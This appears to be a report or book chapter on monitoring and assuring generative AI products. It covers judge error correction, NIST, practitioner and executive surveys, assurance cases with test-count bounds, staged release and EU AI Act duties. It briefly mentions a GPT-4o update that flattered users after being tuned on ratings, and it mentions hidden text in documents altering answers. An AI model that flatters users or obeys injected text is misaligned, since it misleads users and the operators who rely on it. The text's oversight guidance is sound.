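Most companies already monitor their software, but with tools that weren't designed for the faults specific to generative AI. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) found that the tools practitioners named most often included Prometheus, which collects measurements from servers, and Grafana, which turns them into charts. Such tools typically show how many requests arrive, how long each takes and how many end in an error.

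A web server attaches a numerical code to each reply. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 500 upwards mean that the server failed. If a product tells a customer that the return period is 60 days when it is 30, the reply still arrives in a second or two, complete, correctly formatted and with a code of 200. The monitoring charts show no difference between the wrong answer and the right one, so a product can have perfect uptime while it misinforms every customer who asks about returns.

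*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study from inside Microsoft, shows what conventional tools detect. It analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models for customers. Engineers sorted each incident by cause, and they agreed about 90 percent of the time when they relabelled a sample as a check.

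| Cause | Share of incidents | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | 60% | A request takes too long, or the processors run out of capacity |
| Infrastructure | 20% | A broken machine or a badly configured deployment |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or wrong technical information attached to a request |
| Operations | 4% | A faulty rollout or a badly set alert |

The incidents closest to output failures were about five "invalid outputs". These were malformed data, such as text that the software could not decode, rather than false statements. The error code counts add up to 156, the total number of incidents, so every incident in the study produced an error code. A fluent wrong answer produces no error code, so it could not have entered the data, however much harm it did.

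The study concerns reliability and is not evidence of how often language models fail their users. It does give some idea of how well monitoring works under favourable conditions. Automatic alerts caught 74 percent of the incidents before a customer reported them, but missed 41 serious faults, even though all 41 produced error codes. A quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours to bring under control in April, and longer than about 49 hours in May.

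The measurements are at least easy to interpret. After Microsoft changed how the platform handles long requests, one customer's rate of timeout errors fell from 2.72 to 0.47 percent between February and March, a drop that could be measured without reading any of the model's answers.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A shop that wants a similar figure for wrong answers has to get it from a judge that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flags come from both groups:

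flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the rate the shop wants to know:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The detector in the earlier example of mistaken blocks had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flagged 2.88 percent of conversations. Used as a judge, it gives

(0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 0.01,

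or 1 percent. If the shop reported the flagged rate without correcting it, it would overstate its failures almost threefold.

The correction works only if the shop knows the specificity very precisely. In the next table, the flagged rate stays at 2.88 percent and the sensitivity at 0.90, and only the specificity that the shop puts into the formula changes.

| Assumed specificity | Calculated failure rate |
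|---|---|
| 0.970 | −0.14% |
| 0.975 | 0.43% |
| 0.980 | 1.00% |
| 0.985 | 1.56% |
| 0.990 | 2.11% |

An error of half a percentage point in the assumed specificity, in either direction, changes the answer by more than half, and an error of a full point can make it negative, which is impossible. Good conversations outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so most flags are false alarms. The formula subtracts an estimate of those false alarms from the total number of flags, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in what is left. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 would move the result only from 1.00 to 1.13 percent.

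This problem is worse when failures are rarer. If only 0.1 percent of conversations contain a failure, the judge flags 2.088 percent of all conversations. A company that believes its judge's specificity is 0.981, when it is 0.980, would calculate a failure rate of 0.21 percent, more than double the true rate. If it assumed 0.979, it would calculate a negative rate.

To measure specificity, staff could take 1,000 conversations they have labeled good by hand and count how many the judge wrongly flags. If it flags 20, the best estimate is 0.98, but with a sample of that size the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.97 to 0.99. According to the table, the shop's failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2 percent.

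Reading the flagged conversations is a better use of time. Suppose staff read a random 300 of the month's 2,880 flagged conversations and find that 94 are real failures. They can then estimate that between about 750 and 1,050 of all the flagged conversations are real failures, without knowing the judge's specificity. Failures that the judge missed are harder to find. If staff also read 1,000 conversations that it passed and find one failure, the total missed could be anywhere from a handful to more than 500. The shop would know that it has at least several hundred failures a month, which is enough to start repairing them, but it couldn't tell whether the rate was 0.9 or 1.4 percent.

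The judge's own error rates can also change when a provider retires the model that serves as the judge and the shop has to replace it. Say the replacement has a specificity of 0.97, but the shop keeps using 0.98 in its formula. The flagged rate rises to 3.87 percent and the formula gives a failure rate of 2.1 percent, so the assistant appears to fail twice as often even though it hasn't changed. To avoid this, the shop can have both judges grade the same stored conversations before it switches.

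### What practitioners told NIST

The most extensive account of the obstacles is a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. It draws on three workshops that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from their references and the participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme.

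They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it asks | An example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the assistant quote the right returns period after a model update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How long do customers wait for a reply? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Do customers understand the advice about wall fixings? |
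| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Has hidden text in a supplier's document changed any answers? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does the shop handle its logs of conversations lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do furniture accidents become more or less common? |

Output failures fall into several of these categories. An answer that misstates a store's returns period belongs under functionality, a technically correct but confusing answer under human factors, and an answer that an attacker provoked under security. A company that gives each category to a different team could easily have three partial counts of bad answers and no total.

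A larger share of the workshop comments than of the research papers concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. If so, deployers have more help with stopping attackers than with preventing misunderstandings by honest customers, though the misunderstandings are probably the larger problem for a furniture shop.

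The lack of trusted standards is a notable gap in every category. Participants wanted to know which tools anyone had assessed, and said that it is often unclear what to measure. The right measure depends largely on how the product is used. One that suits a furniture shop would be of little help for the bear, so a firm that builds monitoring tools cannot easily sell the same tool for both.

For functionality, the report describes a shortage of ground truth, meaning examples with known correct answers. Correct labels for live conversations are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also asked how to set a baseline and how far results can move from it before someone should act. Without a baseline from its first weeks, the shop can't tell whether a failure rate of 1 percent is an improvement.

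Information is also split between companies. A provider doesn't know how people use its model in someone else's product unless the deployer monitors that use and reports back. The deployer can't see inside the model. Contracts and privacy law may prevent either company from sharing its records. Participants also pointed out that companies have few incentives to report incidents, and that customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring.

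Two of the participants' concerns were about measuring the wrong thing. The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where data are easy to get, such as when a company monitors response times because its servers already record them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. For example, OpenAI trained and tested an update to GPT-4o partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, and the updated model flattered users.

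The report documents what informed people find difficult about monitoring. It was not designed to measure how many companies monitor their products or how many failures they catch, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the findings, still lists basic questions as unsettled, including how often to monitor and whether to base monitoring on the level of risk.

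### How little anyone has tested monitoring

Researchers could partly fill these gaps by testing monitoring tools on live products, but they have seldom done so. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on monitoring machine learning systems in production. Of these, 37 are academic and 57 are grey literature, meaning material such as company blogs and product documentation that appears outside academic publishing. In 78 of the sources, the writers present a method or tool:

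| How the writers tested it | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or under controlled conditions | 24 |
| In live production | 9 |

The nine live evaluations make up under 12 percent of the total. Controlled tests are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether a tool would notice the shop's returns error among 3,300 conversations a day, or whether staff would still be reading its alerts after a month of false alarms. The evidence on generative AI is weaker than on other kinds of machine learning because it consists mostly of grey literature and vendors' claims. Vendors have more reason to publish cases in which their tools caught a fault than cases in which the tools missed one.

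Naveed and colleagues also found that existing tools largely automate watching the system, detecting problems and alerting someone. People still do much of the work of setting up the monitors, investigating causes and making repairs. No source covered an entire production system. A deployer that buys a monitoring product therefore probably still needs staff who can deal with the problems it detects.

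The 2025 practitioner survey by five of the same researchers gives some idea of what happens inside companies. Its 91 respondents included machine learning engineers, software developers and project managers. The researchers recruited 63 of them through social media and direct messages, and 28 through a paid survey platform. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of at most ten people. The respondents worked on many kinds of machine learning, so only some of their answers concern generated text.

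Seventy-seven percent of respondents said they monitored their systems in production, but an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both findings could be true, because someone who monitors one model out of five would count as monitoring in the newer survey. People who care about monitoring are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

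Seventy percent of respondents had run into problems in production. Of the problems they described, 38 percent concerned the quality of the model's output, 25 percent slow responses, and 14 percent infrastructure. In the Microsoft data, by contrast, almost all serious incidents involved failed or slow service. The systems were different, but so were the methods of collecting problems. Practitioners could report a hallucination they happened to see, while Microsoft's incident records came from a process that monitored errors and complaints about service.

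Neither method would reveal a wrong answer that nobody recognised. In the survey, about three-quarters of respondents who monitored their systems had encountered problems, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't. Part of the difference may be because teams with simpler products see less need for monitoring. But since monitoring is unlikely to cause faults, some of the teams that reported no problems had probably just not found them.

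Once they noticed a problem, 16 percent of respondents took less than a day to locate and fix it, and 44 percent took one to two days. Nearly 40 percent needed three days or more, including 12 percent who needed more than a week. Respondents estimated these times from memory, and the estimates can't include the time before anyone knew something was wrong. They are still in line with the roughly five days that OpenAI needed for GPT-4o.

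Fewer than a third of the respondents chose methods other than automation, but those who worked on generative AI often monitored it by hand because they couldn't find suitable automatic tools. One of them explained that generic monitors for systems with document retrieval are not feasible because correct answers vary so much between fields. Others described false alarms, noisy alerts and difficulty choosing thresholds. Only about a third of the participants answered the question on difficulties, so the percentages for these complaints are based on about 30 people. The complaints are still believable, and a judge that raises two false alarms for every real failure would be expected to cause alert fatigue.

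### What executives say about failures and preparation

Surveys of executives have much larger samples, but they provide less direct evidence about the product. Board members rarely see conversation logs and usually hear about a failure only after several other people have decided it is worth mentioning.

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), a press release of 14 October, reports on a survey of large companies in Europe and the Middle East. In the survey, 80 percent of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior managers in the past year. IBM stresses that only 40 percent changed their AI governance policy or framework. That figure covers only the organisations with an incident, so it equals about 32 percent of all respondents.

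Between 14 and 24 September 2026, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, notes that IBM counts agent failures, data exposure, wrong AI decisions and security breaches as incidents. The 80 percent therefore mixes output failures with vulnerabilities and leaks. Nordqvist also warns against treating an unchanged policy as inaction, since a company may have retrained its staff or repaired the software. The furniture shop, for example, wouldn't need a new framework if it corrected its policy page the same day.

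*AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026), a Korean article on the IBM survey, reports that 98 percent of respondents said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who should answer for a bad result from an AI agent, the most popular choice, the head of information or technology, got only 17 percent. Asked what they needed before agents spread further, 30 percent named records that would let them check an agent's decisions in real time, and 29 percent named the authority to stop every agent in the company at once. When adoption outpaces governance, 56 percent of the large firms surveyed carry on within risk limits they have set themselves, while 33 percent wait.

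BSI, the British standards body, reports a similar share of companies with AI failures. Its *Human by Design* (2026), published in November, repeats two results from its study *The cost of AI failure*: 75 percent of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the last year, and 38 percent had a programme for governing AI. The summary does not define a failure. An executive might reasonably count a chatbot's wrong answer, an outage or a project that never worked, and these call for different remedies.

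Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. BSI's 2025 survey found that 32 percent of executives felt AI had been a source of risk or weakness for their business. The questions differed, so the rise from 32 to 75 percent in a year is less alarming than it would otherwise be. A company can have a failure without its executives regarding AI as a weakness.

Questions about procedures are easier to compare. According to AI Data Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*, 32 percent of organisations in the 2025 survey had a process for logging problems or inaccuracies with AI tools, and 29 percent had one for managing AI incidents. In the October 2026 study, 47 percent had a formal process for managing incidents, according to *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026). Preparation has probably improved, though differences in samples or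 wording could account for some of the rise. The 2025 logging figure is more worrying than the incident management figure from that year, because the later steps depend on logging.

Having a process on paper also doesn't mean that it works. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71 percent of organisations had never run an exercise in responding to an AI incident, according to ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (SC Media, 2026) describes another ISACA poll, in which 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could switch off an AI system in a security emergency. The furniture shop would only have to switch off a chat window, but if a refund agent is paying out $1,000 a day, each day's delay in switching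 it off means another $1,000 paid out.

IBM sells AI technology and advice on governing it. BSI's *Businesses 'sleepwalking' into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness* mentions that BSI published an international standard for managing AI in late 2023 and certifies companies that meet it. Both sponsors benefit if executives think that failures are common and governance is weak. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it is no reason to think the figures are false. For example, IBM reported that "only 40%" of companies changed their policy after an incident, but "four in ten" would have been just as accurate.

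An executive survey also can't measure how many bad answers reach customers. Boards hear only about incidents that somebody noticed and thought serious, which would rarely include a wrong answer about a returns period. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one because it notices more of them.

### Checks from outside

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can still find errors that its own monitoring has missed, by asking the product questions they already know the answers to. Suppose a local newspaper runs an election chatbot on a rented model. A consumer group asks it 200 practical questions about voting, such as when registration closes, and finds that 20 answers are wrong or outdated.

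In this invented case, one answer in ten is bad. With only 200 questions, the true rate for questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 7 to 15 percent.

Voting logistics suit this kind of test well because election offices publish the rules. Testers therefore have the ground truth that participants in NIST's workshops said they lacked, and they don't have to guess a judge's specificity.

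Such a test doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers choose the questions, and real voters may ask easier ones or check the answer on an official website. "Outdated" answers also have a different cause from invented ones. If a model gives last year's rules, its owner can supply a document with the current ones in hours, without changing the weights.

The group also has to test the newspaper's chatbot rather than the provider's app, because the app can contain instructions and checks that the programming interface lacks, such as the system prompts that Anthropic applies only to its own products.

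Deployers can make the same mistake. The newspaper or the furniture shop rents access to the programming interface, so its customers get no protection from a safeguard that works only in the provider's app. A deployer that tried out the app before choosing a model may have tested a safer product than the one it launched.

If the newspaper then says it has corrected the answers, anyone with the original questions and the current voting rules can check this claim, and check it again after every update.

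## Designing assurance for generated content

A deployer cannot list in advance every answer its product will give, and neither testing nor monitoring will catch every bad one. The deployer still has to decide whether to launch and, every month afterwards, whether to keep the product running. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision as a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

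*Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), another chapter from Anderson's textbook, defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Considering one kind of failure at a time makes the task manageable. The furniture shop can't show that its assistant never fails, but it can estimate how often the assistant misstates the returns period and how often it gives dangerous advice about wardrobes. Anderson adds that assurance used to concern whether engineers had built a product correctly, but now increasingly concerns how long and how diligently the vendor will patch it. The shop's assurance case therefore has to explain how it will run the assistant as well as why the assistant is ready to launch.

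### A case for the furniture shop

Suppose the shop claims that its assistant, running on a named version of the model, is acceptably safe for answering customers' questions about furniture, orders and returns on its website. The claim depends on a sub-claim for each kind of output failure. The figures in this example are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that withdraws it |
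|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic: fewer than 1 conversation in 500 contains an off-topic answer | 3,000 test conversations, with one off-topic answer | Customers ask for roughly what the testers asked for | Seven off-topic answers in a monthly random sample of 1,000 |
| False: fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000 misstates a price, delivery date or returns rule | 30,000 test conversations with no such error | The catalogue and policy pages are correct | 20 confirmed errors in a month, or the same error to five customers |
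| Unsafe: fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions about wall fixings get a generated answer instead of an approved text | 3,000 such questions, all of which brought up the approved text | The approved text is correct | One dangerous answer to a customer |

The shop's managers have to decide which failure rates are acceptable by considering the harm, because testing can't determine that. At 100,000 conversations a month, the first limit allows up to 200 off-topic answers, which waste a little computing. The second allows up to ten false answers, which would cost up to $400 a month if each cost $40 to correct. A falling wardrobe could kill a child, so the shop doesn't rely on generated text at all for that topic.

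The assumptions need to be checked as carefully as the tests. If the policy page is wrong, an assistant that quotes it accurately will still pass every test that uses the page as its answer key. The shop should assign someone to check the page.

The shop should also write down before launch which findings would make it withdraw a sub-claim, because afterwards it can always find a reason to explain away a bad result. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite its expert testers' doubts, because other results looked good. If the shop withdraws a sub-claim about returns, it could keep the rest of the assistant running and send every question about returns to its staff while it repairs and retests that part.

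### How much a clean test proves

The figure of 30,000 tests comes from a short calculation. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. By the usual convention, that is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

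(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3.00, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, the shop would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month that it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
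| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

A product that passes a few hundred tests without a failure could still fail a thousand times a month, though such results can convince the people who ran the tests. Even after 30,000 clean tests, it could still fail about ten times a month.

The run can include failures, but each one increases the number of tests needed. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. A single error in 30,000 tests therefore raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the shop would need about 47,000 tests with only that one error to get back to 1 in 10,000. It also can't fix the error, repeat the same 30,000 questions and count them as 30,000 tests without a failure, because it has now adjusted the assistant to pass them.

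Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours, so the shop would probably use an LLM judge and read only the conversations it flags. A judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of good conversations would leave staff with about 600 to read. If it also misses a tenth of the failures, the shop needs about 33,000 conversations for the same bound.

For rare and dangerous questions, testing the topic directly takes much less work than testing a representative set of conversations. Suppose 1 percent of customers, or 1,000 a month, ask about wall fixings. A representative set of 30,000 conversations would include only about 300 of those questions, and even if all 300 went well, the shop could still be giving ten bad answers a month on that topic. If it tested 3,000 questions about wall fixings instead and found no bad answers, the possible number would fall to one a month, with a tenth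 of the work.

### Attackers, new customers and new models

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. Testers often violate independence without noticing. If a language model writes 30,000 test questions by rewording each of 300 originals a hundred times, and the assistant treats all versions of a question alike, the shop learns about as much as it would from 300 tests, so the bound is 1 in 100.

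Before launch, the shop has no conversations with the assistant to sample, but it probably has years of emails and chats between customers and staff. Questions taken from these, with their spelling mistakes left in, make better tests than invented ones. They are still an imperfect guide, because people ask an assistant for things they rarely ask shop staff to do, such as writing an essay.

Customers also change, so failures can rise even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the assistant fails once in 100,000 ordinary conversations but once in 100 about cots, and 0.1 percent of conversations are about cots. At 100,000 conversations a month, that comes to about two failures. If the shop then advertises a nursery range and the share about cots rises to 5 percent, it gets about 51 failures a month. The old tests were sound, but they no longer give the right overall failure rate because they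 were based on the earlier mix of customers.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 describes people who aren't looking for failures, but an attacker looks for them on purpose. Someone who sends a different prompt every second will make 10,000 attempts in under three hours. More random testing hardly helps with this. For the refund agent, the security part of the case should instead rest on limits outside the model, such as the cap of $50 per refund and $1,000 a day. Ordinary payment software with an exact specification enforces these limits, so engineers can test whether it ever issues a refund above $50.

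When the provider replaces the model, the count of clean tests restarts at zero, because updates regularly break some answers that were right before. A small edit to the system prompt raises the same problem, but less severely. It would be reasonable to repeat the tests on dangerous topics and a few thousand general questions after an edit, and to reserve the full set of tests for a new model.

### What has to exist at launch

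Narrowing the assistant's task is the protection that takes the least work, and the shop has to do it before launch. A narrower assistant has fewer chances to fail and needs less evidence. If the shop wants 3,000 tests for every topic, three topics take 9,000 tests and thirty take 90,000. It can start with returns, orders and the catalogue, and add interior design later with its own tests. Adding a topic later is much easier than taking a feature away from customers who are used to it.

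Products should also launch with limited permissions, for the reasons that apply to the refund agent. Developers can loosen the limits with experience. An agent might start with refunds of up to $20 and move to $50 after some months without a serious mistake.

For high-stakes answers, the deployer can use fixed text that a person wrote and a competent colleague approved. The software recognises the subject of the question and sends the matching text, so the model writes nothing. For prices and returns periods, the software can insert the number from the database into a template. The deployer should have fixed text ready at launch for every danger it can foresee, and can add more as customers' questions reveal others. The software can still misidentify the subject, as the Doubao toy apparently did when it misheard a reporter. A toy maker therefore needs to test which questions trigger its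 fixed texts. It also needs to write them for a child.

Human review is the right protection for actions that are hard to undo, as long as there aren't many of them. Sending 1 percent of the shop's conversations to staff before the customer gets an answer would take about 33 hours of work a month. The shop needs this kind of review at launch for large refunds. It can start by reviewing a small sample of ordinary conversations after they end, then increase the sample over time. A reviewer who approves 99 of every 100 refunds will probably begin to approve them without looking, and an occasional planted false claim can test for this. A talking bear has no reviewer, which is one more reason to keep its task narrow.

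#### Staged release and stop thresholds

In a staged release, the deployer gives the product to a small random group of customers and enlarges the group as evidence comes in. By definition, a staged release has to start at launch. It also provides questions from real customers, which laboratory tests lack.

Suppose the shop offers the assistant to 1 percent of visitors for a month, which gives 1,000 conversations, and staff read them all. A fault that affects 1 conversation in 100 will almost certainly appear, and it will cause about ten bad answers instead of the thousand it would have caused at full scale. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing. If staff find no faults that month, the bound is 3 in 1,000. A second month at 10 percent of visitors, again with no faults found, lowers it to about 3 in 10,000. Staging therefore catches common faults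 before they affect many customers, but it is likely to miss rare ones, for which the shop still depends on targeted tests and fixed text. It also catches only the faults that someone measures, as OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update showed.

A stop threshold is the number of failures, chosen in advance, at which the deployer stops or restricts the product. The shop claims that its assistant gives at most ten false answers a month. If the threshold were 11, the shop would often shut down an acceptable assistant by chance. With a threshold of 20, an assistant that averages ten failures a month would reach it about once in 24 years, while one that averages 30 would reach it in about 98 percent of months. The shop also needs its rule about the same error reaching five customers, because otherwise an assistant could give the wrong returns period to ten people a day for two days before anyone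 had to act. These calculations assume that the shop finds every failure, so a shop that finds only half should halve the threshold.

Cloud companies give similar advice. AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* recommends thresholds with a set route for escalating problems, and shutdown mechanisms linked to guardrail measurements. AWS sells many of the tools involved, but the shop could meet this part of the advice with a spreadsheet, a staff rota and an off switch. The shop needs thresholds at launch, but it can adjust them once it knows its normal rates.

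#### Rollback, incidents and retesting

A deployer can prepare for a rollback like OpenAI's by saving each working combination of model version, system prompt, documents and guardrail settings. It needs to save them together because they depend on one another. The first launch has no earlier version to return to, so the shop needs a different fallback, such as its old search page and a telephone number. It will need this fallback again when the provider retires the old model. The shop should test switching to the fallback on a copy of the site before launch.

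AWS recommends that all changes to a live system go through an approved, automated process, with an emergency route that requires explicit approval and leaves a full record. Such a process would have made the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 much harder. It is easier to introduce at the start, because imposing it later is unpopular.

At launch, the shop needs only a short incident plan covering who decides, who can switch the assistant off at the weekend, where the logs are and how to write to affected customers. Exercises and more detailed procedures can follow in the first months. Customers should also have an obvious way to report a bad answer. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also point out that mature high-risk industries systematically record near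 misses, and that AI has no widely used equivalent. The shop could do this on a small scale by recording every dangerous draft that a guardrail stops.

Retesting happens after launch, whenever the provider changes the model, but the shop has to prepare for it beforehand. It needs a stored set of questions with correct answers, and it should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, which is plenty of time to run existing tests but rather short for writing 30,000 new ones. Some of the questions should be new each time, because staff gradually tune the assistant to the ones they know.

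### Who supplies the evidence

Neither company can write the whole case alone, because each lacks information that the other has. A sensible division for a hosted model looks like this:

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses | Publishes test results and known failures of the model | Checks which of them matter for its own customers |
| Changes | Gives notice and keeps fixed versions available | Retests before switching |
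| Attacks | Trains the model against them and watches for abuse across customers | Limits what a successful attack can do |
| False answers | Reduces invention in general | Keeps its documents correct and checks answers against them |
| After a failure | Repairs faults in the model | Stops the product, tells customers and puts things right |

Air Canada's defeat in Moffatt's case suggests that the deployer can't pass all the responsibility back to the provider. But the deployer can ask for the information in the first column before it signs a contract. A small shop has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, so it will often have to rely on whatever the company publishes.

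### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law requires some of these practices, mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the compliance dates.

The Act uses "provider" differently from the way software companies usually do. The term includes anyone who builds an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even if the system runs on someone else's model. A shop that builds its own assistant is therefore probably the assistant's provider, while the AI company is the model's provider. In the rest of this account of the Act, "provider" has the legal meaning.

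An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It can also be a product covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment.

A recruiter's system that scores CVs would normally be high-risk. The furniture assistant is not, and the refund agent probably is not either. Most ordinary chat assistants fall outside these rules. When the European Commission prepared the original proposal, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

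The talking bear is harder to classify. Toy safety law is on the Annex I list, but Anderson notes that European toy makers generally certify their own products, and a toy that needs no independent assessment stays outside the high-risk rules. Under the 2026 amendment, AI used only for convenience or to assist users is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the AI in a bear that tells a child where to find knives is a safety component.

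*Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up monitoring in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan, both of which will be voluntary.

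Under *Article 73*, the provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. It has to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits, counted from the day it learns of the incident, depend on the harm:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

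Providers may submit an incomplete first report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as a way to give early warning and hold providers accountable. If the same company or group developed both the model and the system, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the draft guidance, a deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours. A deployer of a high-risk system should therefore have a contact at the provider who answers at weekends.

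Article 73 also affects how a company may repair a fault. The provider must investigate without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. If the provider of a high-risk system wanted to remove instructions one at a time, as xAI did with Grok, it would have to do so on a copy or inform the authorities first. Switching the system off to protect people seems compatible with the rule, since it is not an investigation. A saved version of the whole product makes it easier both to test on a copy and to switch the system off.

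#### The dates after the amendment

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must make clear that people are not talking to a human | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
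| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment's wording leaves some doubt about when monitoring and incident reporting begin. It postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the main duties of their providers and deployers. The monitoring and reporting duties, in Articles 72 and 73, are in Chapter IX, which it does not postpone, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists both duties as applicable since that day for many products under Annex I. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting.

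The bank's reading is more convincing, because both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule defining those systems does not apply until the later dates. But neither source can settle the question, and a cautious provider would start collecting data earlier. The Commission's guidance may help. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written around the time the amendment came into force, the Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73, due in August 2025.

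High-risk systems on the market before the later dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before those dates, but it may be brief for generative products because a new model could well count as a significant change.

If a wardrobe falls on a child because of the assistant's advice, the harm is serious enough to qualify as a "serious incident", but the shop doesn't have to report it under Article 73 because the assistant isn't high-risk. Other laws on product safety and liability may still apply. The model's developer may have its own duties if the model is among the most powerful, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a voluntary code under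 which these developers track, document and report serious incidents and take corrective action. American rules target the same few firms. California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York has adopted the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

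The Act's new ban on sexual images comes closest to settling whether safety can wait until after launch. It covers products made to generate such images, and any image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards, both to prevent them and to correct observed or reported misuse. A provider therefore needs safeguards at launch and a working process for correcting misuse afterwards, whether or not its product is high-risk. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

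### When the case becomes paperwork

An assurance case can turn into a document that exists to satisfy a regulator or protect the company in court. Independent evaluation schemes such as the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing product security, were supposed to help buyers see risks, but Anderson thinks they ended up as a "liability shield", particularly in the public sector and banking.

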